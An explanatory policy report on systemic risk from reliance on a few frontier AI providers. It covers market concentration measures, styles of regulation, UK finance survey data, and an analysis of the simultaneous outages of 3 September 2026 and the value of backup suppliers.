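# Systemic risk from a few frontier AI providers, and the choice between light-touch and prescriptive regulation

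## What do "systemic risk", "light-touch" and "prescriptive" mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. These models write text and software, analyse documents and images, and carry out long tasks for users. A few companies supply them to hospitals, banks, software firms and governments. One concern, familiar from banking and electricity, is whether a fault at one supplier could bring down much of what depends on it. Lawmakers also have to choose between relying mainly on general law and setting binding duties in advance. People debating these questions use "systemic risk", "light-touch" and "prescriptive" loosely, and "systemic risk" has two different official meanings.

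### From chips to users

Researchers define frontier AI in two ways. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines it by ability alone, as a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems in existence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the system could be dangerous, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition by ability is more useful for questions of dependence, because a hospital that relies on a model loses it in an outage whether or not the model is dangerous. Under this definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because a rival has released a better one.

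The supply chain begins with chip companies, which make the specialised processors that models run on. Cloud companies install those processors in data centres and rent out the computing power. A provider is a company that develops a frontier model and supplies it to others. It needs computing power to train the model, which means adjusting the model's many internal numbers (its parameters) until it performs well, and to process each customer request. Some companies play more than one of these roles.

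Most customers never hold a copy of the model. Their software sends requests over the internet to the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and receives answers back. Anderljung and colleagues list APIs, chatbots and open release as common routes from developer to user. Open release produces an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. An application company then builds the model into a product, such as a tool that drafts doctors' notes. A hospital buys the tool, and its patients may never learn that a model was involved in their visit.

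The EU's 2024 AI Act has its own names for these roles. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a company that builds a model into an AI system as a "downstream provider", and an organisation that uses the system in its work as a "deployer". The Act's term "provider" covers not only the developers of frontier models but also any company that markets an AI system under its own name.

A fault at any point in the supply chain can affect everyone further down, and they may not be able to tell where it came from. The hospital knows who sold it the note-taking tool, but it may not know which model the tool uses or whose data centre the model runs in.

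### Systemic risk as the failure of a whole

The older meaning comes from banking. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts", and the evidence for it is that most of the parts move together. After the 2008 financial crisis, staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators) wrote a definition for the G20 governments. Their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance. Under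 that last condition, trouble among banks is not systemic if households and firms can still borrow and pay as before.

The same guidance explains why companies do not remove such risk on their own. Each bank weighs its own risks against its own returns, and has little reason to consider the damage its failure would do to everyone else. The IMF, BIS and FSB recommend three criteria for judging how much an institution matters to the system: its size, how readily others could take over its services, and how closely it connects with the rest of the system. These criteria also fit AI providers fairly well. They become how much work runs on a provider's models, whether customers could switch to another model the same day, and how many other services would stop if the provider's did.

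*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects definitions of systemic risk from fields outside finance, including nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The definitions share a concern with large-scale harm and the idea that connections between components let a small failure grow in ways that are hard to predict. In plain words, systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a system disables or badly damages much of the whole.

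Parts of a system can fail together through common exposure or contagion. In common exposure, many organisations suffer at once because they depend on the same thing. Suppose that 300 clinics dictate prescriptions into software that runs on the same model. One night the provider installs an update that makes the model misplace decimal points, and by morning all 300 have wrong doses in their records, though the clinics have no dealings with each other. In contagion, harm passes from one organisation to the next through the links between them. Suppose that a haulage firm's AI scheduler breaks down and its lorries do not arrive. A factory then runs out of parts, and a shop that sells the factory's goods has nothing to put on the shelves, though neither the factory nor the shop uses AI.

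Common exposure is a problem even when the supplier is fairly reliable. Suppose ten firms each have a 1 per cent chance of losing their AI service on any given day. If they use ten unrelated services, the chance that all ten lose service on the same day is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, so in practice it never happens. If they all use one service, the chance is 1 per cent, or three to four days a year. The average number of failures is the same in both cases (one firm every ten days), so a firm that looks only at its own record will see no difference. But when the shared service fails, none of the ten can take on the others' work. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than independent failures would, and both common exposure and contagion produce correlated failures.

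Kaufman and Scott found three uses of "systemic risk" in the banking literature, and they fit this division fairly well. The first is a large shock that hits most of the economy at once. The second is a chain of failures in which each bank's default bankrupts the next. The third is a mix of the two, in which one bank's failure makes depositors look for other banks with similar exposures and withdraw their money before they know which are sound. Something similar could happen with AI if one hospital made a serious error and others with the same model switched it off while they checked it.

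In the evidence on American banking that Kaufman and Scott reviewed in 2003, trouble spread almost exclusively between banks with the same or similar risks. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits in it or had lent to it. The government protected them all, but congressional staff later calculated that only 27 would have become insolvent without that protection, even at a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss. The rest had enough capital to absorb such a loss. The review predates the largest financial crisis in decades, so it does not settle how dangerous contagion is. It does show that a chain of failures stops wherever an institution holds a large enough buffer. For an organisation that relies on AI, the nearest thing to capital is a second supplier, or staff who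 can still do the work by hand.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As a shortcut, officials presume that a model poses systemic risk once the computation used to train it passes a set threshold. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, they should adjust this threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

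How much the definition covers depends on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues consider reading in three ways. If it means that a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be absent from weaker models, the definition excludes many risks, because older models pose many of the same kinds. If it means only that the risk comes from something advanced models can do, such as producing text, the definition excludes very few. Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition, but conclude that the law as written supports a middle reading, in which the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones, so a risk that is about equal in both does not count, however high it is.

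An invented case shows how the two meanings differ. Most of a country's health insurers sort claims with a cheap, three-year-old model that is well behind the frontier. A fault in the provider's systems takes the model offline for two weeks. Insurers stop paying, and hospitals run short of cash and cancel operations. This is plainly systemic in the sense used in finance, because the failure of one part stopped much of the system. It is not systemic on the middle reading of the AI Act, because the danger did not come from a capability that only the most advanced models have. A lawyer might answer that the most advanced models are the most widely used, so their outages do the most damage. Hacker and colleagues make a similar argument about discrimination. That argument might make an outage of a frontier model count as systemic, but it would not cover the three-year-old model.

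Conversely, a new model that could guide an amateur through making a chemical weapon may pose a systemic risk in the AI Act's sense even if no business depends on it.

Hacker and colleagues regard the Act's definition of systemic risk as a mistake, because decades of research on the subject have studied how components interact, while the Act defines it by the properties of a single component. They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to place duties only on frontier models, such as sparing small companies or drawing a clear line, but they object to making that limit part of the definition. This seems right, since a law can reasonably cover just a few models but should not imply that the others cannot cause systemic harm.

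### Regulation as several choices

How light or heavy regulation is depends on at least four decisions, which a legislature can make separately. People often combine them into a single scale.

One question is how specific to make the duty. Schuett and colleagues use the example of a road, where the law can set a limit of 70 miles per hour or tell drivers to go at a reasonable speed. With a numerical limit, drivers know in advance what is allowed, and a camera can check whether they comply. If the law only requires a reasonable speed, drivers have to decide what that means, and someone else later decides whether they were right. The equivalents for AI would be a rule that developers must test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and a principle that frontier systems should be safe and secure. A duty can also fall anywhere between these two, and how specific it should be may differ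 from one duty to the next.

Rules also differ in timing. The law can act before harm occurs, by requiring a licence, insurance or a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe), or afterwards, through lawsuits, fines and orders to withdraw a product. The company itself, an outside auditor or a state inspector may check compliance, or nobody may check until a customer sues. Penalties range from compensation for one customer to a ban on sale.

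People have confused these decisions in debates about British financial regulation. Before 2008 the Financial Services Authority, then the United Kingdom's main financial regulator, was a leading advocate of principles over detailed rules, yet its rulebook ran to several thousand pages. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) quotes an EU commissioner who in 2007 recommended "light touch", principle-based regulation for finance as though the two were the same. After the crash, critics blamed principles-based regulation for having been light-touch. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) separates what a rulebook looks like from how the regulator behaves, and points out that officials can enforce detailed rules flexibly or apply broad principles rigidly.

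The decisions still affect one another. Black argues that if a regulator punishes every small breach of a vague principle, companies will demand precise instructions to protect themselves, and the principles will turn into detailed rules.

### The four styles

The four main styles of regulation are common combinations of these decisions. The sample duties below are invented, and all deal with the problem of customers suddenly losing a model they rely on.

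Light-touch regulation sets few binding duties in advance and relies instead on general law, liability, voluntary standards and disclosure. A typical duty would be that a provider must not mislead customers about how reliable its service is. The provider would not be required to have a backup, though a customer who loses money may be able to sue.

Under principles-based regulation, the law sets a binding goal and lets the company choose how to meet it. For example, a law might require a provider to take reasonable care that customers can depend on its service. The regulator can make such a rule as demanding as it chooses.

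Management-based regulation requires a company to write, publish or follow its own risk plan: "A provider must publish a plan that identifies how its service could fail and what it will do in response, and must follow that plan." This differs from principles-based regulation, although Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars treat the two as the same. A company with a fine safety record and no plan would satisfy the principle but break the management-based rule. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain that a management-based rule applies when a company plans, while other rules apply when it acts or to the results it produces. In one of their examples, American meat and poultry processors must identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they can eliminate a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, set their own limit for each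 point, monitor the limits and keep records. Inspectors can read the plan and take samples, but a plant does not need its plan approved before it starts work.

Prescriptive regulation sets specific, binding duties in advance, and an authority checks compliance and can penalise or block providers that break them. For example, a rule might require a provider to restore service within four hours of a failure and to give customers 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model. A duty can specify a result, such as restoring service within four hours, or a method, such as keeping a spare copy of the model in a second data centre.

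| Style | How specific | When it applies | Who checks | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch | Few duties particular to AI | Mostly after harm | Customers and courts | Compensation, or a fine under general law |
| Principles-based | States a goal | Before and after harm | Regulator, case by case | Fine, or an order to change conduct |
| Management-based | States what a plan must contain | Before harm | The company, then a regulator or auditor | Fine for a missing, inadequate or ignored plan |
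| Prescriptive | States an act or a measurable result | Before harm | Regulator, by inspection or test | Fine, or a ban on sale |

Disclosure is the hardest duty to classify. Coglianese and Lazer classify it by purpose. If a law makes companies publish information so that customers can choose better, publication is the goal, and lawmakers can pursue it in any of these styles. If the law aims to make managers notice a danger and deal with it, Coglianese and Lazer count the duty as an elementary form of management-based regulation. Two laws with almost the same wording can therefore belong to different styles.

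## How few companies supply frontier AI, and does that look lasting?

How much common exposure AI creates depends on how many suppliers there are and how evenly customers are divided among them. Both differ between chips, cloud computing and models. Measured concentration also depends on the metric, since a company can receive most of the spending in a market while doing less than half of the work.

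### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the combined share of the three largest companies, but it doesn't show how that share is divided among them. Suppose the three largest companies in one market have 30 per cent each, while in another the largest has 88 per cent and the next two have 1 per cent each. The top three have 90 per cent in both markets, but the failure of the largest company would affect nearly three times as many customers in the second.

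The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use when they review mergers, separates these cases. It is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares:

HHI = s<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>

Squaring gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 100<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, and a market of many small companies scores close to zero. The first market above scores about 2,700 and the second about 7,750. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it, which is easier to picture. The first market is equivalent to nearly four such companies and the second to a little more than one.

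### Chips, clouds and models

Frontier models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief with data up to April 2026, puts the American chip designer Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 90 per cent in 2023. That share alone gives a concentration index of 8,100. But the figure is three years old, and some cloud companies now also run AI on chips of their own design, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing may be lower.

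Cloud computing has more suppliers. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, with 61 per cent going to Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). These figures cover every kind of cloud computing, from company websites to AI training, not just the data centres that frontier models need.

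For models, the most detailed recent figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Menlo, a venture capital firm, estimates how companies divide their spending on model APIs. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took 55 per cent. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took 31 per cent and Google took 9 per cent. The index is therefore:

55<sup>2</sup> + 31<sup>2</sup> + 9<sup>2</sup> = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

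The remaining 5 per cent of the market could add at most 25 points. The market is about as concentrated as one with two and a half equal suppliers, compared with about three and a half a year earlier.

| What the shares count | Largest | Second | Third | Top three | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU market, 2023 | Nvidia 90% | – | – | – | At least 8,100 |
| Cloud spending, third quarter of 2025 | Amazon 29% | Microsoft 20% | Google 13% | 62% | At least 1,410 |
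| Cloud spending, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26% | Microsoft 19% | Google 16% | 61% | About 1,360 |
| Model API spending, 2025 | Anthropic 40% | OpenAI 27% | Google 21% | 88% | At least 2,770 |
| Model API spending, 2026 | Anthropic 55% | OpenAI 31% | Google 9% | 95% | About 4,070 |

Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a report that puts Anthropic first. Its evidence is also mainly American. The findings draw on a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies, according to a Chinese news report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Menlo's broader estimate covers all company spending worldwide on putting generative AI to use, including finished applications. That spending had reached a rate of $177 billion a year, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69 per cent of it, up from 50 per cent in 2025.

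Other measures give a different order at the top. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) compares several of them. Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, found that 43.8 per cent of the US businesses in its index paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8 per cent paid OpenAI. Businesses that paid both count towards both figures. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, recorded more spending on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September, for the first time since February 2024. Neither source covers much of the largest companies' use, since these companies often buy through negotiated contracts or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Nobody has a complete count, and the measures disagree about which company is first, but Anthropic and OpenAI are at or near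 the top of every list.

### Outside suppliers in British finance

The best evidence on how much of an organisation's work depends on outside AI, which market shares do not measure, comes from British finance. Two of the sector's regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), surveyed firms about AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The regulators published the fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed every question. Participation was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial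 services* (2026), so firms with more interest in AI may be over-represented. The regulators caution against comparing years directly because the respondents and the survey's scope changed.

Subject to that caution, UK financial firms' dependence on outside suppliers has risen in each survey since 2022. Third parties supplied 17 per cent of firms' AI systems in 2022, 33 per cent in 2024 and 39 per cent in 2026, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). The rise was steeper among "high-materiality" systems, which a firm itself rates as having a large impact, for instance because they affect many customers or the firm's solvency. Third parties supplied 35 per cent of these in 2024 and 53 per cent in 2026.

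High-materiality systems made up only about 7 per cent of all the systems that firms reported in 2026, so high-materiality systems from third parties made up less than 4 per cent of the total. Ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of all systems, so they also heavily influence the average. Forty per cent of firms rate dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63 per cent expect to do so within one to three years.

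To measure how far firms rely on the same suppliers, the regulators also asked each firm in 2024 to list its top three outside providers of cloud services, models and data. The three most commonly named providers in each category made up 73 per cent of all mentions for cloud, 44 per cent for models and 33 per cent for data. Two years earlier, the shares were somewhat above 73 per cent for cloud, 18 per cent for models and 25 per cent for data. DIGIT reports that in 2026 the top three accounted for 79 per cent of reported relationships with cloud and computing providers.

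The 44 per cent for models and Menlo's 95 per cent measure different things. The 44 per cent is a share of mentions, and each mention counts equally however much the bank spends with the supplier. The 2024 survey also covered AI of every kind. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, an older technique that combines many simple decision trees, and foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots) made up only 17 per cent of uses. By 2026, generative AI made up 56 per cent of systems, so the 2024 figure may be a poor guide to how much British finance now relies on the leading model developers.

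### Why there are so few suppliers

The main reason so few companies supply frontier AI is that a provider must pay for a model before it sells anything. Suppose two providers each spend $1 billion on training, then 50 cents on each task they run for customers. If the first sells a billion tasks and the second sells 100 million, the average cost per task is $1.50 for the first and $10.50 for the second. If the models are equally good, the second provider cannot match the first one's price without losing money. It could catch up by winning more customers, but it has to survive the losses until then.

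These costs recur because a model stays at the frontier only until someone releases a better one. According to 岳, Menlo puts 2026 spending on model development at $102.5 billion a year and calculates that each dollar brings in $1.70 of revenue across the industry. A newcomer has to spend roughly as much as the leaders without their revenue. Complying with regulation can add to these costs.

Even a company with enough money may be unable to obtain the computing power it needs. The OECD describes chip-making as an industry with high fixed costs and long development times, in which output responds slowly to higher prices. Customers have also built their software around existing chips, which makes it expensive to switch to a new designer's chips. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. When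 chips or electricity are short, companies that own data centres on that scale can keep capacity for their own models, while smaller developers have to rent what is left, often from a rival.

Size brings other advantages. A provider with many users can learn from how they use its models and improve them, which attracts more users. It can also sell one model for many purposes, such as writing software, answering customers' questions and reading contracts. This lets it recover the training cost from several markets, which economists call an economy of scope. The falling average cost in the example above is an economy of scale.

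The line between cloud companies and model developers is also weakening. Google is both, and can bundle its models with services that customers already buy from it. Haranas reports that Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud companies for the first time in 2026, with 2 and 3 per cent of the market. Apart from the financing ties between these companies, a customer's cloud supplier can also be the seller of its model, so that leaving one means leaving both. The OECD adds that developers may give their best models only to chosen partners, and cites Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos models to a select group of companies for cybersecurity reasons. The restriction gave those companies something that their competitors could not buy, though it may well have been sensible.

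### The evidence of competition

The OECD calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic" (a few sellers dominate it), but finds that those sellers compete strongly and that new ones keep entering. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers offering language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models they offered rose from 22 to 453.

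The OECD's main tool is what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the set of models that offer the best quality for their price. Each month, its economists find the cheapest model available at each level of quality, as measured by common benchmarks. Three years ago two developers had a model on the frontier, and now eight do, including large technology companies and newer specialists from the United States and China. A model usually stays on it for only a few months before a better or cheaper one displaces it.

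That is good evidence of rivalry, but weaker evidence that customers have eight alternatives at the top. A cheap model of middling ability can be on the OECD's frontier if nothing equally good costs less. The group of most capable models is smaller. The OECD also says that data on market shares are hard to find, so its count covers what developers offer, not what customers buy. Menlo's figures suggest that customers have not spread out in the same way, since the top three's share of API spending rose from 88 to 95 per cent in a year.

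Prices have fallen fast. The OECD's price index for language models, which adjusts for quality, dropped by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, which is equivalent to halving about once a year. An established oligopoly would not normally give that much away. Customers' bills may rise all the same, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens per task than a chatbot does. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and providers usually charge by the token.)

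Customers also switch providers. Google's share of API spending fell from 21 to 9 per cent in a year, according to Menlo Ventures, although Google owns one of the three largest clouds and has been gaining customers there. For a simple use, such as summarising documents, a developer who works through a service like OpenRouter can change models with little effort. Switching is harder for a company that runs agents. It needs software to decide which agents may act, what each may access and what happens when a step fails, and a provider can supply that software along with the model. In the August 2026 survey that Marshall reports, 44 of 169 companies expected a provider's own service to do this job by the end of the year. The most common main concern about such an arrangement, named by 48 of the 169, was that it would limit their choice of models and tools. If agents do more of the work, customers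 may have more need to switch providers but find it harder.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models offer another way to avoid depending on a few providers, because a customer can run one on its own machines or rent it from any of several hosting companies. The best are Chinese and some months behind the frontier, which is close enough for much everyday work. 岳 cites Menlo figures showing that open-weight models handled 19 per cent of the tokens American companies used in September 2026, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent over the same period.

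The two trends are compatible because open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed models. Out of every 100 million tokens, the 19 million that go to open-weight models cost about $2.50 and the other 81 million cost about $57, so open-weight models account for about 4 per cent of spending, as Menlo found. Revenue figures therefore overstate how much of the total work depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They may be a better guide to the most valuable work, if companies pay the higher price mainly for tasks that cheaper models cannot do.

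Spending on open-weight models is also concentrated. Chinese developers account for 89 per cent of American companies' spending on them, and one family of models, Moonshot's Kimi, accounts for 61 per cent. The consequences are milder than with closed models, because if Moonshot shut down, its customers could keep running the copies they have. But they would still share any flaw in the model.

### Contested is not the same as diversified

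Economists call a market contested when the leader can lose its place to a rival. On the evidence above, the market for frontier models is contested, which protects customers from high prices and stagnant products. It may not protect them from common exposure to a few providers.

Customers who all switch to the best model can make a market more competitive and their own failures more correlated. If 100 hospitals do this, and the best model comes from provider A in the first year, B in the second and C in the third, each provider has a third of the business over the three years, which gives a concentration index of 3,333. But on any given night all 100 hospitals use the same provider, so the index is 10,000 and one outage cuts them all off. If the hospitals instead divided evenly among four providers and never switched, competition would be weak and prices probably high, but an outage at one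 provider would cut off only 25 hospitals.

Shares of spending also don't show whether customers have a second supplier ready. In the survey that Marshall reports, 75 of 168 companies used OpenAI's agent platform, 65 used Google's, 45 Anthropic's and 31 Microsoft's. These add up to 216, so some companies evidently use more than one. But a company that uses one provider for software and another for customer service depends on both and has no backup, unless it has tested each model on the other's work. Two models from different developers may also run in the same cloud.

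The leader therefore looks likely to change, but the group of leading companies looks likely to stay small because training is expensive and computing power is scarce. The best argument against that forecast is the open-weight models. If they stay only months behind, more companies may decide they are good enough for work that must not be interrupted. So far, companies have moved a growing share of their tokens to open-weight models, but very little of their spending.

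## What happens when a provider goes down or cuts off access?

An organisation can lose access to a frontier model because something breaks or because someone decides to withhold it. Outages are common and usually last minutes or hours. Withdrawals are rarer, but one in 2026 lasted eighteen days. In both cases the customer's main defence is a second supplier, which helps only if it does not fail at the same time.

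### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within 80 minutes of one another. Grok belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI business of SpaceX. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* report the times and causes that the companies published.

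| Service | Began (Pacific Time) | Ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | Fix at 8:17 a.m., all clear at 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

Claude's problems affected its website, API and coding tools. According to the status entries copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), Anthropic's engineers found the cause within fifteen minutes of their first public notice, but they did not name it in those entries. A fault in how OpenAI routed users' requests kept some people out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for about half an hour, and more errors followed. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no incident.

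SpaceXAI gave the most specific account, confirming the Memphis failure and adding, "We'd also like to apologize to our impacted compute partners." Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that the company did not name those partners.

At least one rival, Anthropic, did rent capacity in Memphis. In May 2026 it announced a deal to use all the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) places the data centre in Memphis. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for an "impacted" partner, but the deal does not prove that the outage affected it. Musk said in May that SpaceXAI had already moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude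 Code growth*. If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, a fault confined to that site should not have stopped Grok, and SpaceXAI did not say which site failed. Anthropic also runs Claude on computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It declined to comment when WIRED asked about the outage.

### Shared infrastructure, moving users or coincidence

No company linked its failure to another's in the reporting that followed. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* concludes that the evidence supports several overlapping outages, not a common one. Three explanations remain possible, and the correct one may differ among the three services.

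If shared infrastructure caused the outages, they were a case of common exposure. That explanation fits Claude and Grok quite well, because their troubles began seven minutes apart on a morning when SpaceXAI's partners also had problems. It fits ChatGPT less well, because ChatGPT failed more than an hour later and nothing in OpenAI's statement points to Memphis. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud failure that day, and Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were running normally. Some coverage blamed one of Microsoft's data centre regions in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no such incident in Microsoft's published history. Anthropic could settle the question for Claude by publishing which machines returned errors. If nearly all the failed requests had gone to Memphis, and the errors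 began when the data centre there failed, the Claude and Grok outages had the same cause.

Alternatively, people who could not reach Claude or Grok may have turned to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would be contagion. Something similar seems to have happened during a ChatGPT outage in June 2024, when the AI search service Perplexity told visitors it was over capacity after a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Claude also failed that morning, but its error message described a fault in displaying pages, not a shortage of capacity. On 3 September 2026, complaints about Gemini rose sharply almost as soon as ChatGPT failed, according to Info-Tech Research Group.

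Even if everyone using Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT, they would probably have added only modestly to its normal load. US complaints to the monitoring site Downdetector peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, against about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. Complaints are a poor count of users, but a gap that wide suggests ChatGPT has far more of them. A surge of users from ChatGPT to Gemini is more plausible. OpenAI's traffic records would show whether requests rose well above those of a normal Thursday in the minutes before 7:43.

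The last possibility is coincidence, which is very unlikely if all three failures were independent. If each service is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time, which is close to the published figures, all three would be down together by chance for about four seconds a year. On 3 September they overlapped for at least 34 minutes. But if Claude and Grok shared a cause, only ChatGPT's failure has to be a coincidence. Notebookcheck counted 36 incidents on OpenAI's public list in July and 19 in August. If incidents arrive at random, the chance that at least one begins during an outage as long as Grok's is about 16 per cent at July's rate and 9 per cent at August's. Most incidents are smaller than this one, so the chance of a coincidence on this scale is lower. Incidents also come in runs, which makes chance overlaps more likely at some times than others. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage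 as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted four in four days in July.

A routing error can also arise entirely inside a company. On 14 July 2026, a change to OpenAI's settings sent too much web traffic to too few machines, and ChatGPT's website had problems for 40 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026). If a similar change happened shortly before 7:43 on 3 September, and traffic was normal at the time, that would be good evidence of coincidence.

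On the public evidence, Claude and Grok most likely went down because of a shared failure and ChatGPT because of an unrelated one, though the Memphis link is still an inference. The cause matters because it determines which precaution would help. If the cause was shared infrastructure, a customer needs suppliers that use different data centres. If it was a rush of users, the backup supplier needs spare capacity. If the outages overlapped by chance, any second supplier will usually do.

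### What a second supplier is worth

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was available 99.64 per cent of the time over 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4 per cent for Claude's website. Notebookcheck calculates that this amounts to about eight and thirteen hours of downtime, respectively. A service that is down 0.5 per cent of the time, roughly midway between the two, loses about 44 hours a year.

Suppose a company buys two such services and can switch between them instantly. If they fail independently, the share of time when both are down is:

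0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

A year has 525,600 minutes, so the company has neither service for about 13 minutes a year, compared with 44 hours when it had only one supplier.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of each service's downtime comes from a cause that stops both at once, such as a fault in a data centre they share. That cause accounts for 0.05 per cent of the year, or about 4.4 hours. The remaining downtime, 0.45 per cent for each service, is still independent and overlaps for another 11 minutes or so:

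0.0005 + 0.0045<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.00052

The company now has neither service for about 4.6 hours a year, roughly twenty times as long as before. The second supplier is still worth having because it removes nine-tenths of the downtime. But a third supplier exposed to the same cause would save at most the 11 minutes when separate failures overlap, and none of the 4.4 hours due to the shared cause. Even if only one minute of downtime in every 200 had a shared cause, the time without either service would double, from 13 minutes a year to 26.

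Customers can look up how often each service fails, but not how many of those failures share a cause. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers cannot judge how concentrated their dependence is when several providers fail together and nobody establishes why.

The calculation also assumes that the backup has spare capacity. Suppose service A handles 100 million requests an hour, and service B handles 40 million with capacity for another 10 million. If A fails and customers who make half its requests have chosen B as their backup, B will receive 50 million extra requests an hour but can handle only 10 million of them. A plan that is sensible for one customer can therefore fail when many customers rely on the same backup. The backup must also do the job well enough, and it protects less against bad answers if it makes the same mistakes as the original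 model.

### Failures in a shared layer

Several documented failures show that providers share some of their downtime. On 20 October 2025, a timing fault between automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, erased the address that other software used to find one of its databases in Virginia. The disruption lasted about fifteen hours and took down Perplexity and many services unrelated to AI. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on one of its databases, which doubled the size of a file used by its software for detecting automated visitors. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software crashed. The models themselves had not failed, but many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude for about three hours, and a customer would have gained little by switching from one to the other.

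In July 2026 a supplier's error disrupted OpenAI's services for most of a working day. According to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure provider began routine network maintenance on 23 July, and the provider's system wrongly extended the work to equipment carrying traffic in and out of whole regions. ChatGPT, the API and Codex started returning errors at 7:44 a.m. Pacific Time. Engineers rerouted traffic and service recovered by late morning, but the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic then blocked legitimate requests, causing a second wave of errors. Service fully recovered at 2:26 p.m. OpenAI did not name the provider, but Microsoft is a plausible candidate because its outage history has an entry for its western US region on the same date, according to Notebookcheck.

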